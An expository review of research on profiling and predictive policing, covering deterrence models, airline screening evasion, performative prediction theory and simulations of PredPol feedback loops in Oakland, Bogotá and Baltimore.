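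The interpretation of the figures from Missouri and elsewhere therefore depends on Harcourt's guess about elasticities. If he is right that higher-crime groups respond less, the low hit rates for Black and Hispanic motorists are evidence of prejudice even in a force that tries to minimise crime. If Persico's earnings data are the better guide, extra searches of those groups might reduce crime, and the low hit rates might not be due to prejudice. Dominitz and Knowles accept that a force accused of bias could defend itself by showing that the group it searches most is also the easiest to deter.

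Characteristics that officers see but don't record, such as a driver's behaviour, create a further difficulty. If police maximise finds, every type of motorist ends up with the same hit rate, so researchers can average over types they cannot distinguish. But if police minimise crime, hit rates differ between types, and a racial group's average hit rate may reflect its mix of types more than any prejudice.

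### Choosing search rates without knowing the deterrent effect

All of this leaves an enforcer who wants to reduce crime in an awkward position, because the quantity that matters most is the one that nobody knows. Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, asks how a planner should choose search rates anyway. His planner has no fixed number of searches and pays for each one, which makes it possible to treat each group separately. The expected cost per person in a group is:

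*a* × *p*(*t*) × (1 − *t*) + *b* × *p*(*t*) × *t* + *c* × *t*

Here *t* is the group's search rate and *p*(*t*) is its offence rate at that search rate. The harm from a completed offence is *a*, the cost of punishing an offender is *b*, and the cost of a search is *c*. Manski assumes that *b* is less than *a*, and that searching an offender always prevents the offence from causing harm, as when airport staff find a weapon before boarding.

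A planner who fully knows *p*(*t*) may do best not to search the more crime-prone group. Suppose the harm is 100, the cost of punishment is 20 and the cost of a search is 9. In one group, 10% offend regardless of the search rate. Searching someone in this group saves 8 on average (10% of the difference between 100 and 20), which is less than the search costs, so the planner shouldn't search this group at all. In another group, 6% offend when nobody is searched, and the rate falls in a straight line to zero as the search rate approaches 100%. The formula gives a best search rate of about 19%, which lowers this group's offence rate to 4.9%.

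Manski then assumes that the planner knows much less. The planner knows only one past search rate, the offence rate that went with it, and that more searching never increases offending. The planner therefore can't tell whether additional searching would reduce offending sharply or not at all.

Suppose that enforcers have searched 10% of a group and 8% of its members offended. Let the harm be 100, the cost of a search 4 and the cost of punishment zero. Some policies are bad whatever the deterrent effect is. Any search rate below 10% is one of them, because even if searches deter nobody, each one prevents an average of 8 in harm at a cost of 4. To choose among the remaining rates, the planner needs a rule for dealing with uncertainty, and Manski works out two:

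- The minimax rule picks the policy with the least bad worst case. Above 10%, the worst case is that further searching deters nobody. Each search still saves more than it costs, so the rule says to search everyone.
- The minimax-regret rule limits how far the planner can fall short of the best policy in hindsight. At a search rate *t*, a little more searching might have stopped all offending, which means a loss of 8 × (1 − *t*). Or a rate just above 10% might have been enough to stop it, in which case the rest was a waste of 4 × (*t* − 0.1). The two losses are equal at a search rate of 70%.

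These very high rates come from the assumption that a search prevents harm. If enforcers catch offenders only after the harm is done, as in a tax audit, deterrence is the only benefit. With the same numbers, the minimax choice is then to stay at 10%.

Manski offers no uniquely correct rule, and two reasonable rules give answers 30 percentage points apart from the same data. Better data would probably help more than a better rule. Manski's planner decides only once, but an enforcer who raises the search rate from 10% to 15% and measures the offence rate again has a second point on the curve relating the two rates, which is what studies of tax audits try to obtain. The planner also needs each group's offence rate at a known search rate, which random searches within the group would provide.

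### When more information means less deterrence

Margalioth's claim that properly implemented profiling is always efficient assumes that enforcers can stick to the best policy. *Predictive Policing*, a preliminary draft by Ichihashi (2022), models police who can't. They have accurate information about people and a limited number of searches, and they use each search where it is most likely to find an offence. In this model, better information can increase crime.

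People's legal earnings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who stays honest keeps those earnings. Someone who offends gets 1 if police don't search them and loses 0.5 if they do. Police can search 30% of the population. If police know nothing about individuals, they search at random, and offending is worth 0.55 on average. Everyone whose legal earnings are below 0.55 offends, so the crime rate is 55%.

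Now suppose that police can tell whether someone earns more or less than 0.5. They move searches between the two halves until the hit rates are equal, which happens when they search about 47% of the poorer half and 13% of the richer half. In each half, 60% of people then offend, so the information has raised crime by 5 percentage points.

With full information, everyone offends. The argument has three steps:

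1. Police who want finds will not leave people with different chances of offending. If one person were less likely to offend than another, police would stop searching that person, who would then offend.
2. Deterring everyone would require different search rates for different people, from zero for the richest to two thirds for the poorest. The average is one third of the population, and police can search only 30%.
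3. Some people must therefore offend. Since police know each person exactly and everyone must be equally likely to offend, the only possible outcome is that everybody does.

Deterrence requires police to search some people who turn out to be innocent, but police have no reason to search someone they know is innocent. The result is very sensitive to search capacity. If police could search 34% of the population instead of 30%, the model would predict no crime.

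| What police know | Crime rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 55% |
| Exact earnings of the poorest fifth only | 58% |
| Whether someone is in the poorer or richer half | 60% |
| Everyone's exact earnings | 100% |
| The best possible mixture | 10% |

The best mixture is designed to hide some information from police. In each group, 90% of people have the same earnings and would respond to searches, while 10% earn so little that they will offend anyway. Because police cannot tell the two apart, the searches they make because of the 10% also deter the 90%. Predictive policing software usually does nearly the opposite by trying to pick out the highest-risk people.

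In every row of the table the hit rate equals the crime rate, so police look most successful in the town where everyone offends. If police could commit in advance to the plan that minimises crime, they would search only people whom the searches deter. The crime rate would be about 5%, but no search would find anything. A classifier retrained on those searches would have no positive examples, and a chief who looked at the hit rate would probably cancel the plan.

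How far this applies to real police depends mostly on whether they maximise finds. Ichihashi argues that individual officers have almost no effect on the overall crime rate, so even those who care about crime will act as if only finds matter. That seems plausible for street searches, but less so for an agency that can set search rates centrally and publish them. Full information is also an extreme case, and people would have to know roughly how likely police are to search someone like them. Ichihashi assumes that the information is accurate and free of the feedback in the urn model, so the problem doesn't come from bad data, and a perfect correction for selective labels would leave his result unchanged.

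### Evasion in airline passenger screening

In most of the models so far, people choose only whether to offend. Manski rules out evasion by letting his planner use only characteristics that people cannot alter, and warns that the problem becomes much harder otherwise.

In 2002, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss analysed how offenders could respond to software that selected airline passengers for extra searches. Their argument applies to any classifier that lets people observe their own classification at no risk. A group of offenders can learn which of its members the classifier rates as low risk and have only those members commit the offence. The classifier then catches none of them, and they face only the basic check that everyone gets and any random searches. The money and staff used for the classifier would do more good in random searches.

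Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a small mathematical model of this argument and identified its assumptions. It assumes that the group is large enough to contain a low-risk member, that members are classified independently, so that flagging one gives the authorities no information about the rest, and that scores do not change between the trial and the real attempt. It also leaves out deterrence, since an offender who learns they have been flagged might give up.

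In their main example, a lone offender has a 60% chance of being flagged. The basic check stops 20% of attempts, and the extra search for flagged passengers stops 85%. Without a trial run, the chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%. The offender will attack if the chance is at least 25%, and so goes ahead. With a trial run, an offender who is flagged learns that the chance is only 15% and gives up, while one who isn't flagged goes ahead with an 80% chance of success. The trial run therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

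But the result depends on the 25%. Changing only that number gives:

| Lowest chance of success the offender accepts | Successful attack, no trial run | Successful attack, with trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41% to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, testing makes an attack possible, because a cautious offender would never have tried without the reassurance of a trial run. Martonosi and Barnett also give some admittedly speculative estimates for real airports: a 50% chance of a flag, checks that stop 20% and 50% of attempts, and a lowest acceptable chance of success between 25% and 75%. With those figures, the chance of a successful attack averages 52% without a trial run and 52.5% with one, so for someone who acts alone, deterrence roughly cancels the advantage of testing. Groups do better, as Chakrabarti and Strauss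 predicted. In the main example, two people with independent classifications would raise the chance of success from 41% to 51%.

The model's implications for where to spend effort are clearer. The chance of stopping an attempt is approximately the detection rate of the basic check, plus the chance of a flag multiplied by the extra detection that a flag brings. With the speculative estimates, this is 20% + 50% × 30% = 35%. Raising the basic check's detection rate by five points, with the extra detection unchanged, raises the total by five points, while raising the classifier's chance of flagging an offender by five points adds only 1.5. Everyone goes through the basic check, so offenders cannot avoid it by looking harmless. Because a higher chance of being stopped also deters some offenders from trying, raising it from 35% to 40% reduces the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%. Martonosi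 and Barnett present these results as tentative, since nobody knows the true values.

Evasion also affects the next round of training, because most evaders avoid the extra search that flagged offenders go through. A model retrained on what the searches found, without data on how thoroughly staff searched each person, will treat the evaders' profile as safe.

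## What retraining converges to in performative prediction theory

Several of the economic models settle at a point where neither police nor offenders gain by changing what they do. Machine-learning researchers ask whether a classifier also settles if an enforcer keeps retraining it on data collected after each deployment, and whether the final version is any good. Most work on this question uses a framework that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out in *Performative Prediction* (2021). They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, and their examples include fraud detection and predictive policing.

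### Stability and optimality

A classifier has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The distribution map *D* takes θ and returns *D*(θ), the distribution of cases that arises once the enforcer deploys the classifier with those parameters. For a tax office, *D*(θ) would describe the returns that people file, including fraudulent ones, after they have adjusted to the classifier. The map never changes, so the framework leaves out drift that has causes other than the classifier.

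Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss on a case *z*, which is small when the prediction is close to the outcome. The framework then needs four definitions:

- Performative risk, PR(θ), is the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases from *D*(θ). It measures how badly a classifier predicts the data that it itself brings about.
- Repeated retraining replaces the current θ with the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ′) over cases from *D*(θ). The enforcer collects data under the current classifier and fits the best classifier for those data.
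- A classifier is performatively stable if this step returns the same θ.
- A classifier is performatively optimal if no other θ has a lower PR(θ).

Retraining selects the classifier that performs best on one fixed set of data, so it may not find the optimal classifier, which is the one that performs best on the data it would itself produce.

### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two kinds of coin. The chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ for one kind and 1/2 − μ − εθ for the other, where μ is the coins' natural bias and ε is how strongly a prediction moves the outcome. The model predicts 1/2 + θ for the first kind and 1/2 − θ for the second. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0.

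When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained before any deployment learns θ = 0.2 and predicts 70% heads for the first kind. Deploying it raises the true chance to 74%, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and θ converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% heads and 75% of tosses land heads.

The optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The model at this optimum predicts 83.3% heads when the true chance is 76.7%, yet its loss is lower than at θ = 0.25, because the exaggerated prediction makes the tosses more one-sided and so easier to predict. Retraining would undo the exaggeration, moving θ to 0.267 and then back towards 0.25.

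A negative ε can represent deterrence, which works in the opposite direction. In this extension of the paper's example, heads stands for offending and the two kinds of coin stand for two groups that share a fixed number of searches, so a higher score for the first group lowers its offence rate and raises the second group's.

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successive values of θ | 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 | 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 |
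| Stable θ | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Optimal θ | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Loss at the stable point | 0.1875 | 0.2222 |
| Loss at the optimum | 0.1833 | 0.2214 |
| First kind at the optimum, predicted / actual | 83.3% / 76.7% | 64.3% / 67.1% |

With ε = −0.2, retraining lands alternately above and below the stable point but still converges to it. The optimal model now predicts too little offending in the first group. Deterrence pulls both groups towards 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, so the optimal model achieves a lower loss by deterring the first group slightly less than the stable model does.

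### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. The data then pick out one best θ.
- The distribution map is not too sensitive. If θ changes by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount, and ε is less than γ/β.

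The distance a distribution moves is the share of probability that has to shift, multiplied by how far it shifts. In the coin example, changing θ by 0.1 changes the outcome for 2% of tosses. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the coin with ε = 0.2, that remaining distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Retraining can fail if any condition does not hold. Suppose the outcome always equals 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, for which β and γ are equal. If ε is 1.5, a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75, and grows without limit.

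Another of their examples has a distribution map that jumps, and it has no stable point. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, as if a poacher stayed away from any cell with a predicted risk of 50% or more and set snares everywhere else. A prediction of 0 brings the poacher in, retraining raises the prediction to 1, the poacher leaves, and retraining lowers it to 0 again. Software that sends every patrol to the highest-scoring place could cause similar jumps, because a tiny change in scores can move all the patrols.

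Without strong convexity, even a very weak response of the data to the model can keep retraining from converging. In one example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is proportional to θ times the outcome, and deploying θ produces the outcome εθ. Retraining then picks −1 after any positive outcome, however small, and 1 after any negative one, so it alternates between the two forever.

Another theorem shows that the stable and optimal parameters are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is how fast the loss can change with the data, so the two are close if people respond weakly. But *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Kabra and Patel that retraining can settle far from the optimum under simple and realistic responses.

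### Evasion as strategic classification

Strategic classification is a special case of the framework in which people pay a cost to change their features. It closely matches evasion, because in the standard version the true label stays the same: a fraudulent claim is still fraudulent after its author disguises it. Someone with features *x* chooses new features *x*′ to maximise

*u*(*x*′, θ) − *c*(*x*′, *x*)

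where *u* is the benefit of how the classifier treats *x*′ and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *x*′.

Suppose an insurer investigates claims above a threshold, and fraudsters will cut a claim by up to £200 to avoid an investigation. With a threshold of £1,000, a fraudster who wanted to claim £1,150 files for £1,000 and escapes. The insurer catches only fraudsters who wanted more than £1,200. To catch all those who wanted more than £1,000, it has to anticipate their response and set the threshold at £800. Honest people with claims between £800 and £1,000 then face investigations too.

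Economists call the anticipating choice a Stackelberg equilibrium, after a type of game in which one player moves first and the others respond. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is equivalent to performative optimality. An insurer that only retrains reacts to the last round of disguises, and is guaranteed to end up near that choice only if the conditions above hold.

"Performative Prediction" tests retraining on a credit dataset of 18,357 people, with a simulated response to the classifier. Each person shifted three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the classifier gave each one. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and failed to settle when it was strong. Only the weakest response tested met the theorem's condition for convergence, so the condition may be stricter than many real cases need. But everyone in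 the simulation shifted their features by the same amount, whether or not they would default. In enforcement, offenders usually have more reason than others to disguise themselves, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

The standard version also assumes that people know the classifier and respond to its exact parameters. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic for most settings, since institutions usually keep their models private and people see only some of the predictions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also analyse the case where an institution publishes one model and uses another. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, an institution could publish predictions of 100% and 0% to push the true chances to 80% and 20%, then use those accurate figures itself. Its loss would be 0.16,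 lower than at the honest optimum. A secret or misleading model may therefore improve an enforcer's accuracy, but only by deceiving the people it scores.

### Responses that depend on history

In the basic framework, people's responses depend only on the current classifier. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from both the current distribution and the deployed classifier. For example, a fraud ring that has already paid for fake documents may keep using them after the classifier changes. Stability now requires both a distribution that stays the same under the classifier and a classifier that is the best fit for that distribution.

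Retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1, where ε limits the influence of both the classifier and the previous distribution. For squared error, ε has to be below 0.5, compared with below 1 when the previous distribution has no influence. For example, with ε = 0.6 and a starting value of 1, if the outcome is 1 + 0.6θ, retraining gives 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and settles at 2.5. If the outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous outcome, retraining gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing.

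The second case fails because history adds another influence of the same strength. Slow reactions alone need not prevent convergence. Brown and colleagues also study a population in which some groups respond to the current classifier and others to older versions. Retraining then converges under the original condition, only more slowly. When they simulated three such groups with the credit data and a moderate response, the fastest group got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Offenders who adapt quickly could gain a similar temporary advantage.

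### Where the theory stands

Most papers since 2020 have aimed for stability, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that optimality needs much stricter conditions. The conditions for stability have become weaker. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for any algorithm whose regret (its total extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A neural network's loss is rarely convex in its parameters, but Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a convergence result that instead requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, along with other conditions.

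Finding the optimum is harder because the enforcer has to know how people would respond to classifiers it has never deployed. Some methods estimate this by deploying a series of different classifiers. That could take years if people adapt slowly, and an enforcer may be unwilling to deploy poor classifiers just to learn from them.

The evidence for these results is mostly mathematical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has built a dataset of a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the response to each. Researchers usually add an invented response to a real dataset, as in the credit simulation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge there is no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists in practice, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading the theorems as conditional statements.

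The guarantees also require a lot of data. In Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample theorem, the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a target distance of 0.1, the main term is about 10 trillion cases per round. This is a worst-case bound and real problems probably need far fewer, but the theorem was clearly not meant for datasets like Huang Ni He's, which has only about 30 cells with a find each year.

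### When only searched cases have labels

A bigger gap for enforcement data is that this theory assumes retraining uses cases from *D*(θ) with all their labels, while enforcers have labels only for the cases they searched. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on labelled cases can misdirect the process and undermine its convergence guarantee. They propose a different training objective that keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

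Retraining can also settle at a point that is stable only because labels are missing. For example, an insurer might receive 5,000 online claims and 5,000 phone claims a year and be able to investigate 2,000. It splits the investigations equally between the channels where its model predicts a fraud rate of at least 4%, and an investigation always finds any fraud. In the first year it investigates both channels. The model learns that fraud is rare in phone claims, so the insurer stops investigating them. Online fraud then falls, and phone fraud rises because fraudsters no longer face any risk there.

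| | First year | Every later year |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, online / phone | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 0 |
| True fraud rate, online / phone | 8% / 2% | 6% / 12% |
| Rate the model learns, online / phone | 8% / 2% | 6% / 2% (no new labels) |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 900 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 120 |

The 2% estimate was correct when the insurer made it. It is now 10 percentage points too low, but retraining returns the same model every year because that model fits the investigated claims perfectly. If the insurer had labels for every claim, it would learn the 12% rate, resume phone investigations, see phone fraud fall to 2% and stop again, so the model would alternate like the one for the poacher. The model is stable because the insurer has no labels for the claims it doesn't investigate, and those labels would have led it to change the model.

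The theorem's strong convexity condition fails here because the average loss on investigated claims doesn't depend on the phone estimate. Any estimate below 4% is therefore equally stable. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large parameters when a loss is not strongly convex. Here the penalty would select a single estimate, but without using any evidence about phone claims. Assuming that so few investigations deter nobody, investigating 100 randomly chosen phone claims would find about 12 frauds and immediately expose the error.

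### Stability and harm

Even with complete labels, a stable classifier can leave a lot of crime in place. Suppose the insurer adds £1,000 to the loss for every fraud that occurs. Retraining compares classifiers on existing data, where the number of frauds is the same for all of them, so the addition raises every classifier's loss equally and the stable points don't move. Only the performative optimum can move, because it depends on how each classifier affects the number of frauds.

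Very different outcomes can also have the same ordinary prediction loss. In the poacher example, a prediction of 0 leads to snares and a prediction of 1 keeps the poacher away, but both are completely wrong and have a loss of 1. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that even an accurate model can have unwanted effects in healthcare. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe related results in which a model's probabilities match reality perfectly but its performative risk is still high. For example, a model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated if half of them offend, but it doesn't help an enforcer choose whom to search.

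The framework can include harm if the enforcer aims for optimality and chooses a loss that counts offences. This is easiest under outcome performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features, as in pure deterrence. The enforcer could then estimate how likely each kind of person is to offend after each possible prediction, and choose the prediction with the least expected harm.

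Enforcement data make both parts of this difficult. A classifier that always gives the same kind of person the same score produces no data on what would have happened with a different score. The method also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption fails when resources are limited. Enforcers can usually carry out only a limited number of searches.

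## Simulations on city crime data

A city's crime records come from the patrols it ran, so they can't directly show what a different way of choosing patrols would have produced. Researchers use simulations to estimate this. An algorithm chooses each day's patrols, the simulation adds whatever those patrols would have found to the record, and the algorithm learns from the longer record before choosing again. Researchers have to assume how much crime occurs in each place and how patrols change the share that police record.

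### How PredPol chooses patrol locations

Most of these simulations use the algorithm behind PredPol, which its developers adapted from models of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and crime can behave similarly, for example when burglars return to a street where they have succeeded. The version that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) published divides a city into square cells and predicts the crime rate in cell *n* at time *t* as:

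λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

The background rate μₙ reflects the cell's long-run record. The sum runs over the cell's past incidents, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident leads to θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The program fits μₙ, θ and ω to the recorded incidents.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A cell with a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day has just had an incident, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to its score. Its score of 0.08 ranks it above a cell with a background rate of 0.07 and no recent incidents. After about four days, the added amount falls below 0.02 and the second cell ranks higher.

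Police patrol the cells with the highest scores. Mohler and colleagues say the aim is to deter more crime with the same number of officers. But the formula does not include the number of patrols, so a cell can score highly because it has more crime or because officers looked there more often. Each crime officers find raises the cell's score, briefly through the aftershock term and for longer through the background rate.

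### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug crime in Oakland without using police data. They created a population of simulated residents that matched the census in age, race, income and home location, then used a national health survey to estimate each resident's probability of having used illegal drugs in the past year. The estimated rate of drug use was roughly the same across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

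They then ran PredPol's algorithm on police drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. This run had no feedback, so it shows the algorithm reproducing a pattern already in the records.

In a second run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by increasing the crimes observed in each targeted cell by 20% and putting the extra crimes into the training data for later days. The ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted cells to that in the rest of the city rose above its level in the first run. How far this ratio can rise depends mainly on the 20% figure. If police targeted the same cells every day and the model averaged the record, the ratio would increase by 20% and stop, whereas the runaway in the urn model has no limit. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in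 the Loop* (2018), instead describes the rule as a 20% chance of finding additional crimes.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so users' home addresses don't reliably show where drug crime happens. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey estimates. She is right about the feedback result, because the second run uses only police records. But the claim that those records misrepresent where drug crime occurs does depend on the estimates. About 35% of the recorded incidents involved something other than possession, such as selling, which doesn't have to happen near users' homes.

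Ensign and colleagues treated the same survey estimates as true daily crime rates and ran PredPol on two Oakland districts at a time. They repeated each one-year simulation 300 times. PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and an officer then went to one of the two districts, chosen with a probability equal to its share of predicted crime. In the second half of the year, all the training data therefore came from the simulation.

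The first district's share of predicted crime varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct 56.7%. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the training data with the discarding rule from their urn model, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value. The filter also seemed to work with a different second district, which had only 7 recorded incidents compared with 609 in the first. The estimated daily rates were 2.36 for that district and 3.69 for the first, so the ratio between the two was more than fifty times larger in the historical record than in the estimated rates.

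The filter requires every district to have some chance of a patrol, as in the urn model. Choosing districts at random guaranteed this in these simulations, but PredPol's usual practice of patrolling the highest-scoring cells would not. Ensign and colleagues also warn of possible technical difficulties in a city with many regions, where each region's chance of a patrol is much smaller.

### Unequal victim reporting in Bogotá

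PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company predicts, so the claim about drug offences may not always have been accurate. The company behind HunchLab, a competing program, said that its crime data come from victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) start from these two companies' objections in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*.

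Still, victims or witnesses report about 80% of recorded crime, while police at the scene account for about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). In the urn model with the Oakland crime rates, if discovered incidents made up 6% of the record, the first district's share of patrols would be less than half a percentage point too high. The loop through discovered incidents is therefore probably weak for crimes like burglary. Drug crime is different because it rarely has a victim who would call the police.

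Akpinar and colleagues show that predictions can be badly wrong even when the training data include no incidents discovered by police. They generated artificial crimes for Bogotá with an aftershock model similar to PredPol's, and scaled them to match the victimization rate that a survey found in each district. They then deleted crimes at random according to each district's reporting rate, and trained prediction models on the rest. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report crime.

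If victims report 15% of 200 crimes in one district and 40% of 100 crimes in another, police receive 30 reports from the first and 40 from the second. The second district looks riskier, although it has half as much crime. An aftershock model and a simple moving average both made this kind of error. The aftershock model had the same general form as the process that generated the crimes, so a poor fit can't be the main explanation.

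The Bogotá simulation does not include patrols, so it has no feedback loop. It also gives no reason to expect that the error will always favour the same groups. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. In other research, neighbourhood poverty had no consistent relationship with reporting.

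Dividing each district's reports by its reporting rate would correct the error if the rates were known precisely. The Bogotá survey covers about 10,000 people in 19 districts, or roughly 530 per district. If 15% of respondents had been victims, each district's reporting rate would be based on about 80 people. An estimate of 30% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and dividing by 20% gives a crime estimate twice as high as dividing by 40%.

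### Hotspots from random data

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, blame the model itself. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran PredPol's algorithm for 40 days. Hotspots appeared even though no cell was riskier than any other. They also tested the algorithm on data that began with clusters of crime in 32 cells, and on data imitating crime in Hackney, a London borough that they mistakenly place in Kent.

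Random data always contain some clusters. If 800 crimes land at random on 1,600 cells, about 23 cells will have three or more. In the simulation, police patrolled only the ten highest-ranked cells. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues object that this limit could have created the hotspots, since only ten cells would get patrols even if the model rated every cell equally. They also point out that no hotspots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from the run with random data.

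That seems to rule out the model as the only cause. It may still contribute, because its aftershock term predicts more crime after a chance cluster of incidents. But the cluster lasts only if the patrols sent there add incidents to the record.

### Predictive and traditional policing in Baltimore

The earlier simulations didn't test whether predictive policing is worse than the method it replaces. In traditional hotspot policing, police map past crimes and patrol where they are densest. To compare the two in Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues represented hotspot policing with density maps, which place a small smooth hill at each past crime's location and add the hills together. One map used only the previous month's crimes, and another used all crimes since January 2018, the same data PredPol used.

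The simulations treated the city's police records as a complete list of the crimes that occurred, and each method placed officers for 300 days from 1 January 2019. The eight settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a record with or without reported incidents. Each setting was run 20 times.

In the simulation, every officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. Together, *k* officers detect it with probability 1 − 0.5*ᵏ*. In the settings with reports, each crime also has a 40% chance of a report, wherever it happens. If a crime that is both detected and reported counts once, the record contains the following share of crimes:

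| Officers in the neighbourhood | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% |

A neighbourhood with no officers adds incidents to the record only through reports. When reports are included, the most heavily patrolled neighbourhood can record at most 2.5 times as many incidents per crime as one without patrols.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, meaning officers detected the largest share of crimes. In five settings it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police share, and in six it had the smallest gap in police share relative to crime share. It spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings, while the one-month density map spread them least evenly in all eight.

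These averages hide a change over time. On the last day, the long-term density map was the most accurate method in six settings. Inequality also increased in more settings under PredPol than under the density maps on two of the three measures below, and tied with the long-term map on the other:

| Settings out of 8 in which inequality increased | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
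| Police numbers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police share relative to crime share | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, although the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest under the one-month map. A city that compared the methods over a few months might therefore prefer PredPol, but might prefer the long-term map after a longer test. Semsar and colleagues suspect this but didn't run the simulation for longer, because it would have been harder to separate the feedback from changes in real crime.

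The direction of the racial trend depended on which crimes were included in the data. With aggravated assaults only, PredPol shifted policing towards Black neighbourhoods over time. With all crimes, it shifted policing towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The racial gap narrowed when policing shifted towards the group that had started with less of it. Semsar and colleagues expect such gaps to widen again in the other direction after day 300, but this is a guess.

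The simulation probably shows real differences between the methods, since all three were tested on the same crimes. It is weaker evidence that feedback caused the trends, because the 300 days run from January to late October and crime patterns change with the seasons. None of the eight settings removes the effect of patrols on the crime record. A run in which the methods received data on every crime, wherever officers went, would have shown how much inequality changes without feedback.

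Semsar and colleagues also found that methods which spread officers more evenly tended to detect more crime. The detection formula partly builds in this result, because a second officer in a neighbourhood adds fewer detections than the first. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, two officers in the same one detect an average of 7.5, while one officer in each detects an average of ten in total. In a real city, whether fairness across neighbourhoods reduces detection would depend on how much a second officer adds.

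### Discovery without deterrence

In every simulation with a loop, researchers chose the rule by which patrols add to the record:

| Simulation | Crime that occurs | Effect of patrols on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Oakland police records | 20% more crimes in targeted cells |
| Ensign and colleagues | Survey estimates of drug use | Officers discover crimes only in the district they visit |
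| Chapman and colleagues | Random, clustered or based on Hackney | Patrols feed back into the record |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore police records | Each officer detects 50% of crimes |

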